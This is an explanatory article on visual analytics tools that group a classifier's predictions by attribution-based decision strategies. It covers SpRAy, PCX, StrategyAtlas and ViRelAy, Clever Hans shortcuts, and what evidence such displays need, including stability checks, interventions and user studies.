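# Visual tools that group data points by a classifier's decision strategy, and when they need user studies

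## What a decision strategy is and why data points are grouped by it

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "ship" or "horse", or an insurance application "accept" or "reject". Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and the more accurate ones, especially neural networks, combine their inputs in ways that nobody can work out by reading the program. A classifier may give two photographs the same label for different reasons, even when the label is correct. A decision strategy is the combination of input features or internal concepts that a model relies on for a set of predictions. The term does not imply that the model plans. Researchers have built visual tools that explain every prediction in a dataset, group data points with similar explanations, and show each group to the user as one strategy.

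The explanations are usually attributions, which score each input feature or internal concept by how much it contributed to one prediction. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and drawing the scores over the image as colours produces a heatmap. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute the attributions. This method passes the network's score for a class backwards, layer by layer, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, until the whole score has reached the pixels. The pixel scores therefore add up to the class score: R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x), where f(x) is the network's score for the input x and R_p is the share of pixel p.

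Most attribution methods compute an association between a feature and the prediction, relative to some reference distribution. The feature's causal effect is how much the prediction would change if somebody altered the feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that the two are equal only under assumptions that users rarely state.

### Why one explanation is too little and an average is too much

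A local explanation, such as a heatmap, explains one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a class or a dataset, for example by ranking features by average importance. For a simple model, the difference hardly matters. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with classifiers that tell one species of iris from two others. The linear classifier, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, relied on sepal width for every flower. The nonlinear classifier used different mixtures of sepal width and sepal length for different flowers, so no single list of weights describes it.

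In their example with ships, a deep neural network recognised some ships mainly by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average of the individual heatmaps is brightest at the centre of the image. This average is correct, but it picks out no part of a ship and describes none of the individual predictions. Some global methods are more refined, such as those that synthesise an input to maximise a class score. Even so, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) judge in *Software for dataset-wide XAI* that global methods usually cannot locate individual defects in a model's decisions.

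Reading the heatmaps one at a time avoids the averaging, but it takes too long and the reader misses things. PASCAL VOC, a public benchmark of photographs in 20 classes, has 9,963 images in its 2007 edition alone. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained a network on PASCAL VOC and overlooked a fault in it. The network accepts only square images, so they had filled the margins of oblong photographs with copies of the border pixels. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had come to use the plain margins as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this, and found it only when they clustered the heatmaps with their method, SpRAy. Filling the margins in any other way lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", and random noise lowered it most.

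### Strategy clusters, clusters of similar inputs, and slices

A strategy cluster is a group of data points with similar attributions, which an analyst interprets as one decision strategy. *StrategyAtlas* (Collaris and van Wijk, 2022), which presents a system for displaying these clusters, defines them as groups of data instances that the model treats distinctly and proposes them as a way to understand the model's global behaviour. They fall between local and global explanations because each cluster is small enough to be distinctive and there are few enough clusters to inspect. *ReasonX* (2026) reviews related work on "group explanations", which describe sub-populations that share a prediction and a similar explanation.

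A strategy cluster groups inputs that a model processes in the same way, whether or not the inputs are similar. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, give a small model that illustrates the difference. It computes a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ when the feature x₆ is negative, and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ when x₆ is positive. Two inputs that are identical except that x₆ is just below zero in one and just above it in the other are close neighbours, yet the model uses entirely different features to compute their outputs. Two inputs that differ greatly in everything except the sign of x₆ still go through the same formula. A global ranking for this model would list x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ as important, although no prediction depends on more than two of them.

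The aeroplane photographs show the same thing on real data. In their supplement, Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs and got one group of planes in flight against clear sky. Much of the rest were planes on the ground. When they clustered the network's heatmaps, some of the blue-sky photographs again formed a group, but this time because of how the network used the margins. Clustering the photographs alone would not have revealed this fault.

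A slice is a subset of the data on which the model makes unusually many errors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) requires the average loss in a slice, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is, to exceed the average over the whole population by more than a chosen threshold. The slice's members should also be as coherent as possible so that a person can interpret them. Some methods build slices only from errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), for example, clusters the validation examples that a model got wrong. A strategy cluster, by contrast, need not contain any errors, and some of the most troubling clusters contain only correct predictions.

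### The Clever Hans problem

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who became famous in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic, when he was actually watching his trainer's reactions. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applies the name to predictions that a model makes from accidental correlations in its training data instead of the features its designers intended. A Clever Hans strategy gives right answers by relying on such correlations.

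The standard example comes from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who studied a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model that summarises many small patches of a picture. They scored both models by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures of a class above the rest. On the PASCAL VOC test set, the older model scored 80.45 for "horse", its fourth-best class of the twenty, and the network scored 81.60. Yet the older model's heatmaps concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a copyright tag. The model no longer recognised the horse in one such picture after the researchers edited out the tag, and it labelled a picture of a sports car in a meadow "horse" after they pasted the tag in. Removing the tag made practically no difference to the deep network.

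The test score could not have revealed this, because the training and test pictures came from the same collection. The tag appears in both, so a horse recognised by its tag counts as correct. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) points out that cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one dataset into training and test parts, fails for the same reason. Relying on an irrelevant cue can even raise the test score. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs only to the "happy" utterances in a set of emotional speech recordings. The score for recognising happiness (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.761 to 0.943.

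Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that a classifier's performance can drop sharply when an accidental feature it relies on disappears or changes its distribution, especially for the minority of cases that never had the feature. They cite a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers, which happened to correlate with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a similar problem in speech data, citing a study in which a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent segments of the recordings. Even foundation models trained on vast and varied datasets are still vulnerable, according to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025).

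Clustering the older model's heatmaps for "horse" gave four groups: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. The two tag groups seem to be the same strategy, split because the clustering separates heatmaps by where the relevance lies, and the tag falls in a different place when the picture has a different shape. Treating a cluster as a strategy therefore already takes some interpretation, and calling a strategy "Clever Hans" takes more. For "boat", the older model relied on the water underneath. That works for most photographs of boats, but when Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a picture of a shipwreck on land, the model classified it as "aeroplane". Whether water is a legitimate cue depends on where somebody means to use the model, which a heatmap doesn't show.

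### Three claims that a display invites

Someone who looks at a display of the four horse groups will tend to believe that the groups are stable, meaning that they belong to the model and the data and are not a by-product of one run of the analysis. They will also tend to believe that the model uses what the groups show, and that a person who reads the display draws correct conclusions about the model.

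Each claim about a grouping needs its own kind of evidence. An analyst who claims that the groups are stable must recompute them with other samples, random starting points and settings, and get much the same groups. An analyst who claims that the model uses the features a group shows must remove or alter those features and find that the predictions change accordingly. An analyst who claims that the display leads people to correct conclusions must show that people who have seen it predict or correct the model better than comparable people who have not.

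None of these follows from the others. The two-formula model of Amoukou and Brunel shows how a group could be stable and still misleading. They computed attributions for it with local Shapley values, a popular method that averages how much the expected output changes when a feature's value becomes known, over every possible set of features already known. When x₆ is negative, x₃ plays no part in the output. But in the sets where x₆ is still unknown, the expected output mixes both formulas, so learning x₃ changes it. Amoukou and Brunel show that x₃ then receives a score proportional to the probability that x₆ is positive. If positive and negative values are equally likely, this works out to a quarter of the score x₃ would have if a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ were the entire model. This happens even with exact computation and independent features, so more data or more runs will not fix it. An analyst could get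 identical groups on every run, and each would still show features that the model ignores for its members.

A difference in performance can't replace an intervention as evidence that a classifier uses a feature. In the horse data the deep network, too, did better on pictures with hurdles, but its heatmaps put the relevance on the horse and the rider's knees. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that hurdles merely coincide with a pose that the network recognises well, the horse photographed from the front in mid-jump. Their conclusion again rests on heatmaps, however, and editing the hurdles out of the pictures would have been a stronger test.

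Authors most readily take the claim about readers for granted, since they usually interpret the groups themselves. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a human evaluation of tools that find slices, gives reason to doubt it. Different users formed different hypotheses from the same slice, and even when a description fitted most of the images in a slice, the model did not necessarily underperform on every image that fitted the description. The study evaluated slices rather than groups based on decision strategy, so its results do not transfer directly, but users of a strategy display also have to generalize about the model from a handful of pictures.

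### Who uses such displays

The best kind of explanation depends on its purpose. In *RATE-Analytics*, a project with a Dutch bank and a Dutch insurer, Collaris, Pechenizkiy and van Wijk (2024) talked to the insurer's data scientists and identified four uses for explanations: diagnosing a model, refining it, supporting decisions about individual people, and justifying predictions to customers or authorities. They found the global view through strategies most useful for diagnosis and refinement, and local explanations more useful for the other two. For example, an overview of other people's applications would do little to tell a customer why the insurer rejected hers.

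The main users are model developers, who decide whether to release a model, which features to drop, and which data to clean or collect. Some methods for correcting a Clever Hans strategy also need each training example labeled for whether the accidental feature is present, and developers can use strategy clusters to label many examples at once. Delzer and Bender tried this with SpRAy and found that it worked poorly when the features were complex or the minority groups very small, as is often the case in medicine, where the labels would be most valuable.

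An auditor, inside the company or acting for an authority, must instead decide whether the model's grounds are acceptable at all, for instance whether it relies on something the law forbids. An auditor who uses the display to clear a model needs it to be complete as well as correct, because they cannot tell a strategy that the clustering failed to separate from one that does not exist. Domain experts contribute knowledge that developers and auditors often lack. A pathologist, for example, can say whether a highlighted cell has anything to do with cancer. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tumour tissue, heatmaps let experts check which features a network had learned and helped expose hidden biases in the data.

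## Computing the groups from explanations of single predictions

An analyst who wants strategy clusters has to choose which predictions to explain, compute an attribution for each, make the attributions comparable, decide how to measure the distance between two of them, run a clustering algorithm, and settle on a number of groups. A small invented case shows what these steps do. Suppose that a model has rejected six loan applications, and that an attribution method has divided each rejection score of 0.80 among three features:

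| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| F | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 |

Going by the attributions, the model rejected A and B mainly for their income, C and D for missed payments, and E and F for where they live. The averages obscure these differences. Income contributes 0.28 on average, missed payments 0.29 and the postcode 0.23, which suggests that the model weighs the three about equally. The groups are easy to see in six rows, but finding them in thousands of rows and hundreds of columns takes an algorithm, and the results then depend on its settings.

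### Choosing the predictions

An attribution explains the score of one class, so the analyst has to choose which class. If a model labels a photograph of a horse "cow", the heatmap for "cow" will usually differ from the heatmap for "horse". SpRAy and PCX, the two methods described below, both analyze one class at a time. If classes were mixed, the differences between them would tend to obscure the differences within each class.

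The choice of data also limits which strategies can appear. Delzer and Bender coloured half of the zeros in a set of handwritten digits red, left the remaining digits white, and ran SpRAy on the zeros. The heatmaps fell into two groups, one for zeros that the model recognised by colour and one for zeros that it recognised by shape. If they had explained only the predictions for white zeros, the colour strategy would not have appeared.

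When a dataset has many classes, it is hard to know which to inspect first. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 in its usual form. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* therefore clusters the heatmaps of each class and computes a separability score, so that inspection can start with the highest-scoring classes. The score is high when the groups lie far apart compared with the spread inside them. "Laptop" came first with 4.77 and "stethoscope" second with 1.28, while "sliding door" scored 0.41. Some of the stethoscope pictures had borders added above and below, and the network relied on them. The ranking would miss an accidental feature that a model used for every picture in a class, because there would be no separate groups to find and the class would end up near the bottom.

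### Layer-wise relevance propagation

As the previous section described, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back to the pixels, whose scores add up to it: Σ_p R_p = f(x). Lapuschkin and colleagues give the propagation rule for each layer as

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j ) · R_j

Here j is a neuron whose relevance R_j is already known, i is a neuron in the layer below, and z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, typically its activation times the weight of the connection. The sum in the denominator covers all the neurons that feed j. If j has a relevance of 6 and two neurons contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2. Each neuron then adds up what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The rule distributes all of each neuron's relevance to the layer below, so the total stays the same from layer to layer down to the pixels.

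The rule produces very large relevances when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose that two neurons contributed 5 and −4.9 to a neuron with a relevance of 1. The denominator is 0.1, so the two neurons receive 50 and −49. These still add up to 1, but such large numbers would dominate any comparison between heatmaps. Practitioners therefore use variants of the rule. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the two neurons receive 25 and −24.5. These values are smaller, but half of the relevance is lost, so the sum rule no longer holds exactly. Another variant, the z⁺-rule, counts only the positive contributions.

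The choice of rule affects which groups can form. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier on photographs of faces in which a bold watermark usually went with smiling. In the heatmap for one unsmiling face, the mouth counted in favour of "not smiling" and the watermark counted against it. A rule that drops negative contributions would hide this conflict, so no cluster could form around it.

LRP also takes little compute. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, which introduces PCX, that one backward pass gives relevance scores for every layer. Methods that perturb the features, such as SHAP, need many forward passes for each prediction. The difference matters when the analyst wants to explain a whole dataset.

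### Making the attributions comparable

Suppose the model also rejected a seventh applicant, G, whose contributions are 0.35 from income, 0.05 from missed payments and nothing from the postcode. The proportions are the same as A's, but the rejection score is only 0.40. The distance between A and G is 0.35, five times the distance between A and B, so an algorithm may well put G in a group of its own. Dividing each contribution by the sum of the applicant's absolute contributions gives both A and G the values (0.875, 0.125, 0). PCX normalises its scores this way. Clustering by the angle between attributions, as with cosine similarity, has much the same effect.

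The drawback is that a narrow rejection now looks the same as a firm one. An analyst who wants to know which features the model combines will usually accept this, but one looking for weakly supported decisions should keep the sizes.

Rescaling each feature's contributions separately is riskier. Analysts often standardise raw data so that income in euros doesn't outweigh age in years, but contributions are already all measured in points of the model's score. Standardising them would make a feature that never contributes more than 0.01 count as much as income does.

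### Distance, graph and eigengap

The usual measure of distance is Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two attributions. A and B are 0.07 apart, as are C and D, and E and F. The closest two applicants from different pairs are B and C, at 0.78.

Spectral clustering, the algorithm SpRAy uses, turns these distances into a graph. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes three common ways to do this. The analyst can link all points closer than a threshold, link each point to its k nearest neighbours, or link every pair of points with a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. With a threshold of 0.2, the only links among the six applicants are A–B, C–D and E–F.

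Let W be the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each point's number of links. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W. Its use for clustering comes from an identity that holds for any way of assigning a number f_i to each point:

fᵀLf = ½ Σ_ij w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

The right-hand side is zero only if every two linked points have the same number. Giving each disconnected piece of the graph its own number satisfies this, so there are as many independent solutions as pieces. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of pieces.

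For the pair A and B, the Laplacian has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and eigenvalues 0 and 2. Three such pairs give 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2. Groups in real data are rarely completely disconnected, and weak links between them turn some of the zeros into small positive numbers. The analyst therefore sorts the eigenvalues and looks for the largest gap between consecutive values, called the eigengap. *An Automated Spectral Clustering for Multi-scale Data* (2019) defines each gap as δ_i = |λ_i − λ_{i+1}| and takes the i with the largest gap as the number of groups. In the loan example, δ₃ is 2 and every other gap is 0, which indicates three groups.

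The algorithm then places the eigenvectors for the three smallest eigenvalues side by side as columns and uses each applicant's row as new coordinates. A and B now share one point, C and D a second, and E and F a third. A simple method such as k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres, repeating until nothing changes, can easily separate these three groups.

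The result holds for any threshold between 0.08 and 0.77. But at 0.8, B and C also become linked. The graph then has two pieces, with eigenvalues 0, 0, 0.59, 2, 2 and 3.41. The largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues is 1.41, and it occurs after both the third and the fifth. Counting pieces therefore gives two groups, while the eigengap gives a tie between three and five.

Linking each applicant to the two nearest neighbours gives a worse result. Only one other applicant was rejected for the same reason, so the second link has to go to someone rejected for a different reason. If all links count equally, the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the largest gap suggests five groups. Links also have to go outside the group for any strategy with k or fewer members, because each member has at most k − 1 others to link to. Weighting the links by similarity reduces the problem, but it may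 still be one cause of the difficulty that Delzer and Bender had with very small groups.

Theory is of limited help in choosing these settings. Von Luxburg knew of no theoretical results on how the choice of graph affects the clustering. *An Automated Spectral Clustering for Multi-scale Data* warns that the eigengap works mainly for well-separated groups and fails when some groups are much tighter than others or when scattered points surround the groups. It proposes repeating the search for gaps instead of relying on a single one.

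### SpRAy and the four horse groups

SpRAy, short for spectral relevance analysis, applies this method to heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues first compute LRP heatmaps for the pictures of a class. They then shrink the heatmaps to a common small size, which speeds up the analysis and makes it statistically more tractable. Shrinking a heatmap from 224 by 224 pixels to 20 by 20, for example, reduces 50,176 scores to 400. Next they run spectral clustering and use the eigengaps to decide which clusters to show to the user. They also draw a two-dimensional projection, but treat it as an optional illustration.

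The original paper does not explain why it uses spectral clustering. Delzer and Bender suggest that one reason may be that spectral clustering, unlike k-means, can handle irregularly shaped groups. For example, in a set of heatmaps of horses, the horse's position might shift gradually from the left of the picture to the right. The first and last heatmaps would have little in common, but each would resemble its neighbours, so together they would form a chain. Spectral clustering can keep the whole chain in one group, while k-means would tend to split it.

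Two of the four groups that SpRAy found among the "horse" pictures of PASCAL VOC were based on the same copyright tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. SpRAy separated them because Euclidean distance compares heatmaps cell by cell. Suppose two heatmaps each have a relevance of 1 in a single cell and 0 everywhere else. The distance between them is 0 if the cell is the same and 1.41 if it differs, whether the two cells are neighbours or in opposite corners. A tag that has moved by one cell is therefore as far from the first tag as a horse's head is. Shrinking the heatmaps removes the effect of movements smaller than a cell, but not of larger ones. The two groups probably weren't linked by a chain of tags in intermediate positions either, because photographs come in a few standard shapes, with little in between.

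Different strategies can also produce similar heatmaps. A colour cast and a background texture, for example, can cover the same pixels, so the heatmaps will not show which of the two a model uses. For such cases, Delzer and Bender recommend clustering the relevance scores of a deeper layer, which is more likely to represent the two in separate channels.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* tried to fix the problem of position by using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares how the relevance is arranged within each heatmap and ignores where the arrangement sits. This produced groups such as the faces of great grey owls, and the heads and bright necks of ring-neck snakes, regardless of position and size. But the researchers found it much harder to work out what the members of these groups had in common, so they went back to Euclidean distance, where a group is easy to read if its heatmaps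 all highlight the same corner.

Another fix is to align the heatmaps before clustering them. In *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from scans of healthy people, with 226 scans of each. They clustered the heatmaps twice, once in each person's own anatomy and once after warping them to a standard brain. One network was trained on scans with the skull removed. Its unwarped heatmaps formed several groups, which the researchers attribute to the outline and volume of the brain. Warping merged these groups, but it also hid a sign that the network relied on something other than diseased tissue. The researchers warn that such processing may obscure features that depend on position.

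The heatmaps of a second network, trained to keep its relevance inside the brain, formed groups that matched patients and healthy people, but only after warping. The two networks were about equally accurate, at 77.0% and 75.9%. Alignment therefore helps the grouping when position is a nuisance, but harms it when the model uses position to decide. Analysts often can't know in advance which case applies, so it makes sense to cluster both the aligned and unaligned heatmaps.

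### PCX: clustering concept relevances

PCX, short for prototypical concept-based explanations, does away with positions. Dreyer and colleagues stop the backward pass at a layer inside the network. In an image network such a layer consists of channels, each of which responds to some pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. PCX treats each channel as a concept and adds up its relevance over all positions (u, v):

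ν_c = Σ_uv R_cuv

The result is a concept relevance vector, with one number per channel. If a network detected the copyright tag with the same channels in portrait and landscape pictures, they would get similar vectors, and the two tag groups should merge.

PCX clusters relevances rather than activations, which record how strongly each channel responds. The difference matters because a channel for grass may respond strongly to a picture of a horse even though the score for "horse" hardly depends on that channel. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes ECLAD, which clusters activations pixel by pixel to extract the concepts that a network has learned, whereas SpRAy clusters relevance maps to find recurring strategies.

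For each class k, PCX fits a Gaussian mixture to the concept relevance vectors of the training examples:

p^k(ν) = Σ_i λ_i^k · N(ν; μ_i^k, Σ_i^k), with Σ_i λ_i^k = 1

A Gaussian mixture describes the data as several overlapping clouds. The mean μ_i^k is the centre of cloud i, the covariance matrix Σ_i^k gives its width and tilt, and the weight λ_i^k is its share of the class. Each cloud's mean serves as its prototype, the representative prediction for a strategy cluster. The mean may not match any real picture, so PCX displays the training example closest to it.

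A new prediction goes to the prototype under which its vector is most likely:

ρ*(ν) = argmax_{k,i} log p_i^k(ν)

Here p_i^k is the density of a single cloud. The formula searches over all classes, so a picture that the network labels "carton" may lie closest to a prototype for cats. It also leaves out the weights λ, so common strategies get no advantage over rare ones.

Once PCX has assigned a prediction, it subtracts the prototype from it:

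Δ_i^k(ν) = ν − μ_i^k

Large positive entries mark concepts that the model used more than is typical for the strategy, and large negative entries mark concepts it used less. In Dreyer and colleagues' example, a network labels a picture "flamingo" while relying unusually heavily on water and unusually little on red. In the loan example, applicants E and F have mean contributions of (0.075, 0.025, 0.70). A new applicant with contributions of (0.30, 0.05, 0.45) is closer to this mean than to that of either other pair, and subtracting the mean gives (0.225, 0.025, −0.25). The model relied more on income and less on the postcode than it did for E and F, which a reviewer couldn't tell from the group's name alone.

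Dreyer and colleagues set the number of prototypes by hand and leave an automatic choice to future work. A single prototype for the class "fireboat" shows boats spraying water. Four prototypes separate boats that spray from boats that don't, and distinguish fountains of different strengths. In the class "carton", pictures of cats sitting in boxes got their own prototype only when the researchers raised the number. A low number may therefore hide an accidental feature that affects few pictures, but raising the number makes the prototypes less stable across samples of the data.

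It also makes the covariance matrices harder to estimate. The layer that Dreyer and colleagues often use in VGG-16, an image network, has 512 channels, so each matrix has 131,328 separate entries. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training pictures, or about 160 for each of eight prototypes. With fewer pictures than channels, the matrix has no inverse, so the software has to add a constant to the diagonal to compute the Gaussian density. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few data points. They also tried k-means, which doesn't use covariances, and found it somewhat worse at assigning predictions to the right group.

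PCX's concept relevance vectors are harder to read than heatmaps. A heatmap shows where the relevance lies, but a concept relevance vector is a list of numbers, one per channel. To help users read it, PCX shows example pictures for the most relevant channels. It also uses a restricted form of LRP that sends relevance through only one channel, to show which part of the picture that channel responds to. This assumes that a channel stands for one recognisable thing, which is not guaranteed. Dreyer and colleagues call the choice of the most interpretable concepts an open question.

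### Clustering feature contributions in tables

Tabular data avoid some of these difficulties because each feature, such as income, is always in the same column and already has a name. The attributions are usually SHAP values, which estimate the Shapley values described in the previous section. They follow a sum rule similar to LRP's, except that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

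Two recent papers cluster SHAP values with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions. The analyst sets a minimum group size instead of the number of groups, and HDBSCAN leaves points outside the dense regions ungrouped. This suits the search for strategies, because nobody knows beforehand how many there are, and some predictions may follow no common pattern. The minimum size still determines whether a rare strategy counts as a group or as noise.

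*SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) tests the approach on simulated data in which two features mainly determine the class. One class contained two groups. In one group the first feature was positive and the second negative, and in the other the signs were reversed. The two groups receive the same prediction, but their averaged feature contributions differ. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) repeats the test with three kinds of classifier. All three separated the two groups, and the neural network did so most cleanly. In both papers the researchers built the groups into the data, so the tests show that the method can recover a known structure but give less evidence of how it performs when the structure is unknown.

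Two clusters of attributions do not show that a model has learned two separate rules. An attribution depends on the input as well as the model, so clusters in the data can produce clusters in the attributions. Suppose a model computes x₁ + x₂ for every customer, and an attribution method measures each feature's contribution from a baseline of zero. If half of the customers have the values (2, 0) and the other half (0, 2), the contributions are also (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any clustering algorithm will find two tight clusters, although the model applies one formula to everyone. The two groups still fit the definition of different decision strategies, because the model relies on different features in each.

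Image data have the same problem. For the class "hen", PCX found prototypes for brown, white and black hens. The network may have learned several ways to recognise a hen, or one way that it applies to hens of different colours.

Clustering the inputs as well as the attributions helps tell these cases apart. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) shrinks and clusters both the brain scans and their heatmaps. If the two clusterings agree, the groups may mostly reflect the make-up of the data. If predictions with similar inputs fall into different attribution groups, the difference is more likely to come from the model, though an unstable attribution method could also produce it.

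## Displaying the groups and reading the display

A clustering algorithm only assigns each prediction to a group. To find out what a group's members have in common, an analyst has to look at their attributions and the inputs behind them, usually with an interactive tool. StrategyAtlas and SUBPLEX work with tabular data, such as loan or insurance applications, while ViRelAy and IMACS work with images. All except IMACS centre on a projection, a two-dimensional map in which each prediction is a point and predictions with similar attributions should be close together.

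### StrategyAtlas and SUBPLEX

Analysts often project feature values onto a map with a method such as UMAP and look for clusters. Collaris and van Wijk's StrategyAtlas projects feature contributions instead, onto a map called the StrategyMap. Users treat each separate cluster on it as a candidate strategy.

Three further views help the user interpret a clump. A heat map colours the points by the contribution of one feature to show where on the map the model relies on it. A list of density plots, which are smoothed histograms, lets the user compare clusters on many features at once. A decision tree gives a series of yes-or-no questions that separate a cluster's members from the rest of the data. In the loan example from the previous section, colouring the map by postcode would pick out applicants E and F, and one question would separate them from the other four. A cluster that takes many questions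 to separate may still be a real strategy, but the user will struggle to describe it. Collaris and colleagues, who tried the system on a model for accepting insurance applications, concluded that the insights came from the whole workflow rather than any single view.

*SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar tool that runs inside a Jupyter notebook, where many data scientists write and run their code. It first compresses the attributions with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many columns with a few combinations of them that keep as much of the variation as possible. It then groups the compressed attributions with k-means. The screen shows a projection next to a table with one row per feature. In each row, bar charts show the feature's average attribution in each group, and overlaid histograms show how its attributions spread within the groups. The user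 can sort the features by their importance to one group or by how much their histograms differ between groups.

The user can also override the algorithm's grouping. Drawing a loop around some points on the map, known as brushing, highlights their share of each bar in the table. If the selection looks distinctive, the user can make it a new group with its own colour and bars.

Chan and colleagues demonstrate this on a neural network trained to accept or reject 6,600 credit applicants. Their expert found one group with no notable attributions and removed it as noise. The other five groups depended on recent credit enquiries and late payments, the age of the applicant's accounts, an external risk estimate, an unknown record of late payment, and a record of payments 30 days late.

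Removing the unexplained group made the display tidier, but that group may have been the most important one to keep. In another session, the expert added columns of random numbers to the data and retrained the network. The network gave these columns little weight in the groups with a clear rationale and relatively more in the groups without one. An auditor who discards groups that the attributions don't explain could therefore discard the predictions that rest on noise.

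### ViRelAy, and one reading from start to finish

Anders and colleagues built ViRelAy to display the output of SpRAy and similar analyses. The centre of the screen shows a map of one class's attributions, with points coloured by cluster. The user picks the class, the projection and the clustering from menus. The right side shows the number of points in each cluster and a plot of the eigenvalues, in which the user can look for the eigengap. Hovering over a point shows its picture. When the user selects several points, their pictures appear in a strip at the bottom. The user can switch these pictures to heatmaps, either alone or laid over a grey copy of each picture.

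*Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, a guide to ViRelAy, uses the example of the Fisher vector classifier that relied on copyright tags to recognise horses. The analyst begins by comparing the t-SNE maps of different classes. "Bird" forms one even cloud, but "horse" has several small islands away from the main body. Small islands deserve attention because a strategy that applies to only a few training pictures may depend on something peculiar to them.

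The analyst then hovers over a point in a tear-shaped island and sees a picture of a horse, which explains little. When the analyst selects several points from the island, their pictures appear side by side, and each has a copyright notice at the bottom. The classifier might be relying on the notice, but this is only a guess, since the pictures may have other things in common. Overlay mode shows the positive relevance on the notice, while the horse gets almost none and in some pictures counts against the class. The pictures in the other islands also have copyright notices, with a different notice in each island.

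This reading led the analyst to a real fault, but some of its steps are weaker than they look. The cloud for "bird" could look just as even if the classifier recognised every bird by the sky behind it, so its evenness is weak evidence for the coherent and robust strategy that the guide infers. The heatmaps show the analyst what an island's members share, but they can't independently confirm the islands, because the software computed the map from those same heatmaps. The evidence that the classifier needs the tag comes from the experiment in which Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of one picture and pasted it into another. As with SpRAy's two tag groups, the separate islands don't amount to separate strategies.

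The coloured k-means clusters were of little use for any of the numbers of groups tried in the guide, so the analyst picked out the islands by eye. Lapuschkin and colleagues had found the tag groups by spectral clustering of the same classifier's heatmaps, so differences in settings may explain the failure. But when an analyst defines the groups by eye, any distortion in the map also distorts the groups.

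### IMACS: comparing two models without a map

*IMACS* (Schoop, Wedin and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for comparing two image models. The tool samples 100 pictures for each model and cuts each picture into a 4-by-4 grid. It keeps the five segments of each picture that a fast attribution method rates highest. It then estimates their Shapley values by blurring segments and measuring how the prediction changes. A third network, trained on ImageNet, converts the segments into vectors, and k-means groups segments that look alike.

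An IMACS cluster is therefore a set of similar-looking image segments, such as petals or patches of grass, rather than a strategy cluster. The user can compare how much weight the two models give these segments. Each cluster appears as two rows of thumbnails, one per model. The clusters where the models' average attributions differ most come first, and each row runs from the highest attribution to the lowest. A coloured border around each thumbnail shows whether the model classified the whole image correctly. Small charts show the number of segments, the spread of their attribution scores and the average score for each model.

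Schoop and colleagues tested the display on a model they had deliberately given a fault. They used 3,670 photographs of five kinds of flower and trained one model on the originals. They trained a second model after stamping a watermark at a random place on half of the training pictures of sunflowers. The models scored 94.9% and 91.8% on their respective test sets, and these scores reveal little about what the second model had learned. The researchers then stamped the watermark on half of the test pictures in every class. The first model still scored 95.1%, but the second fell to 79.6%.

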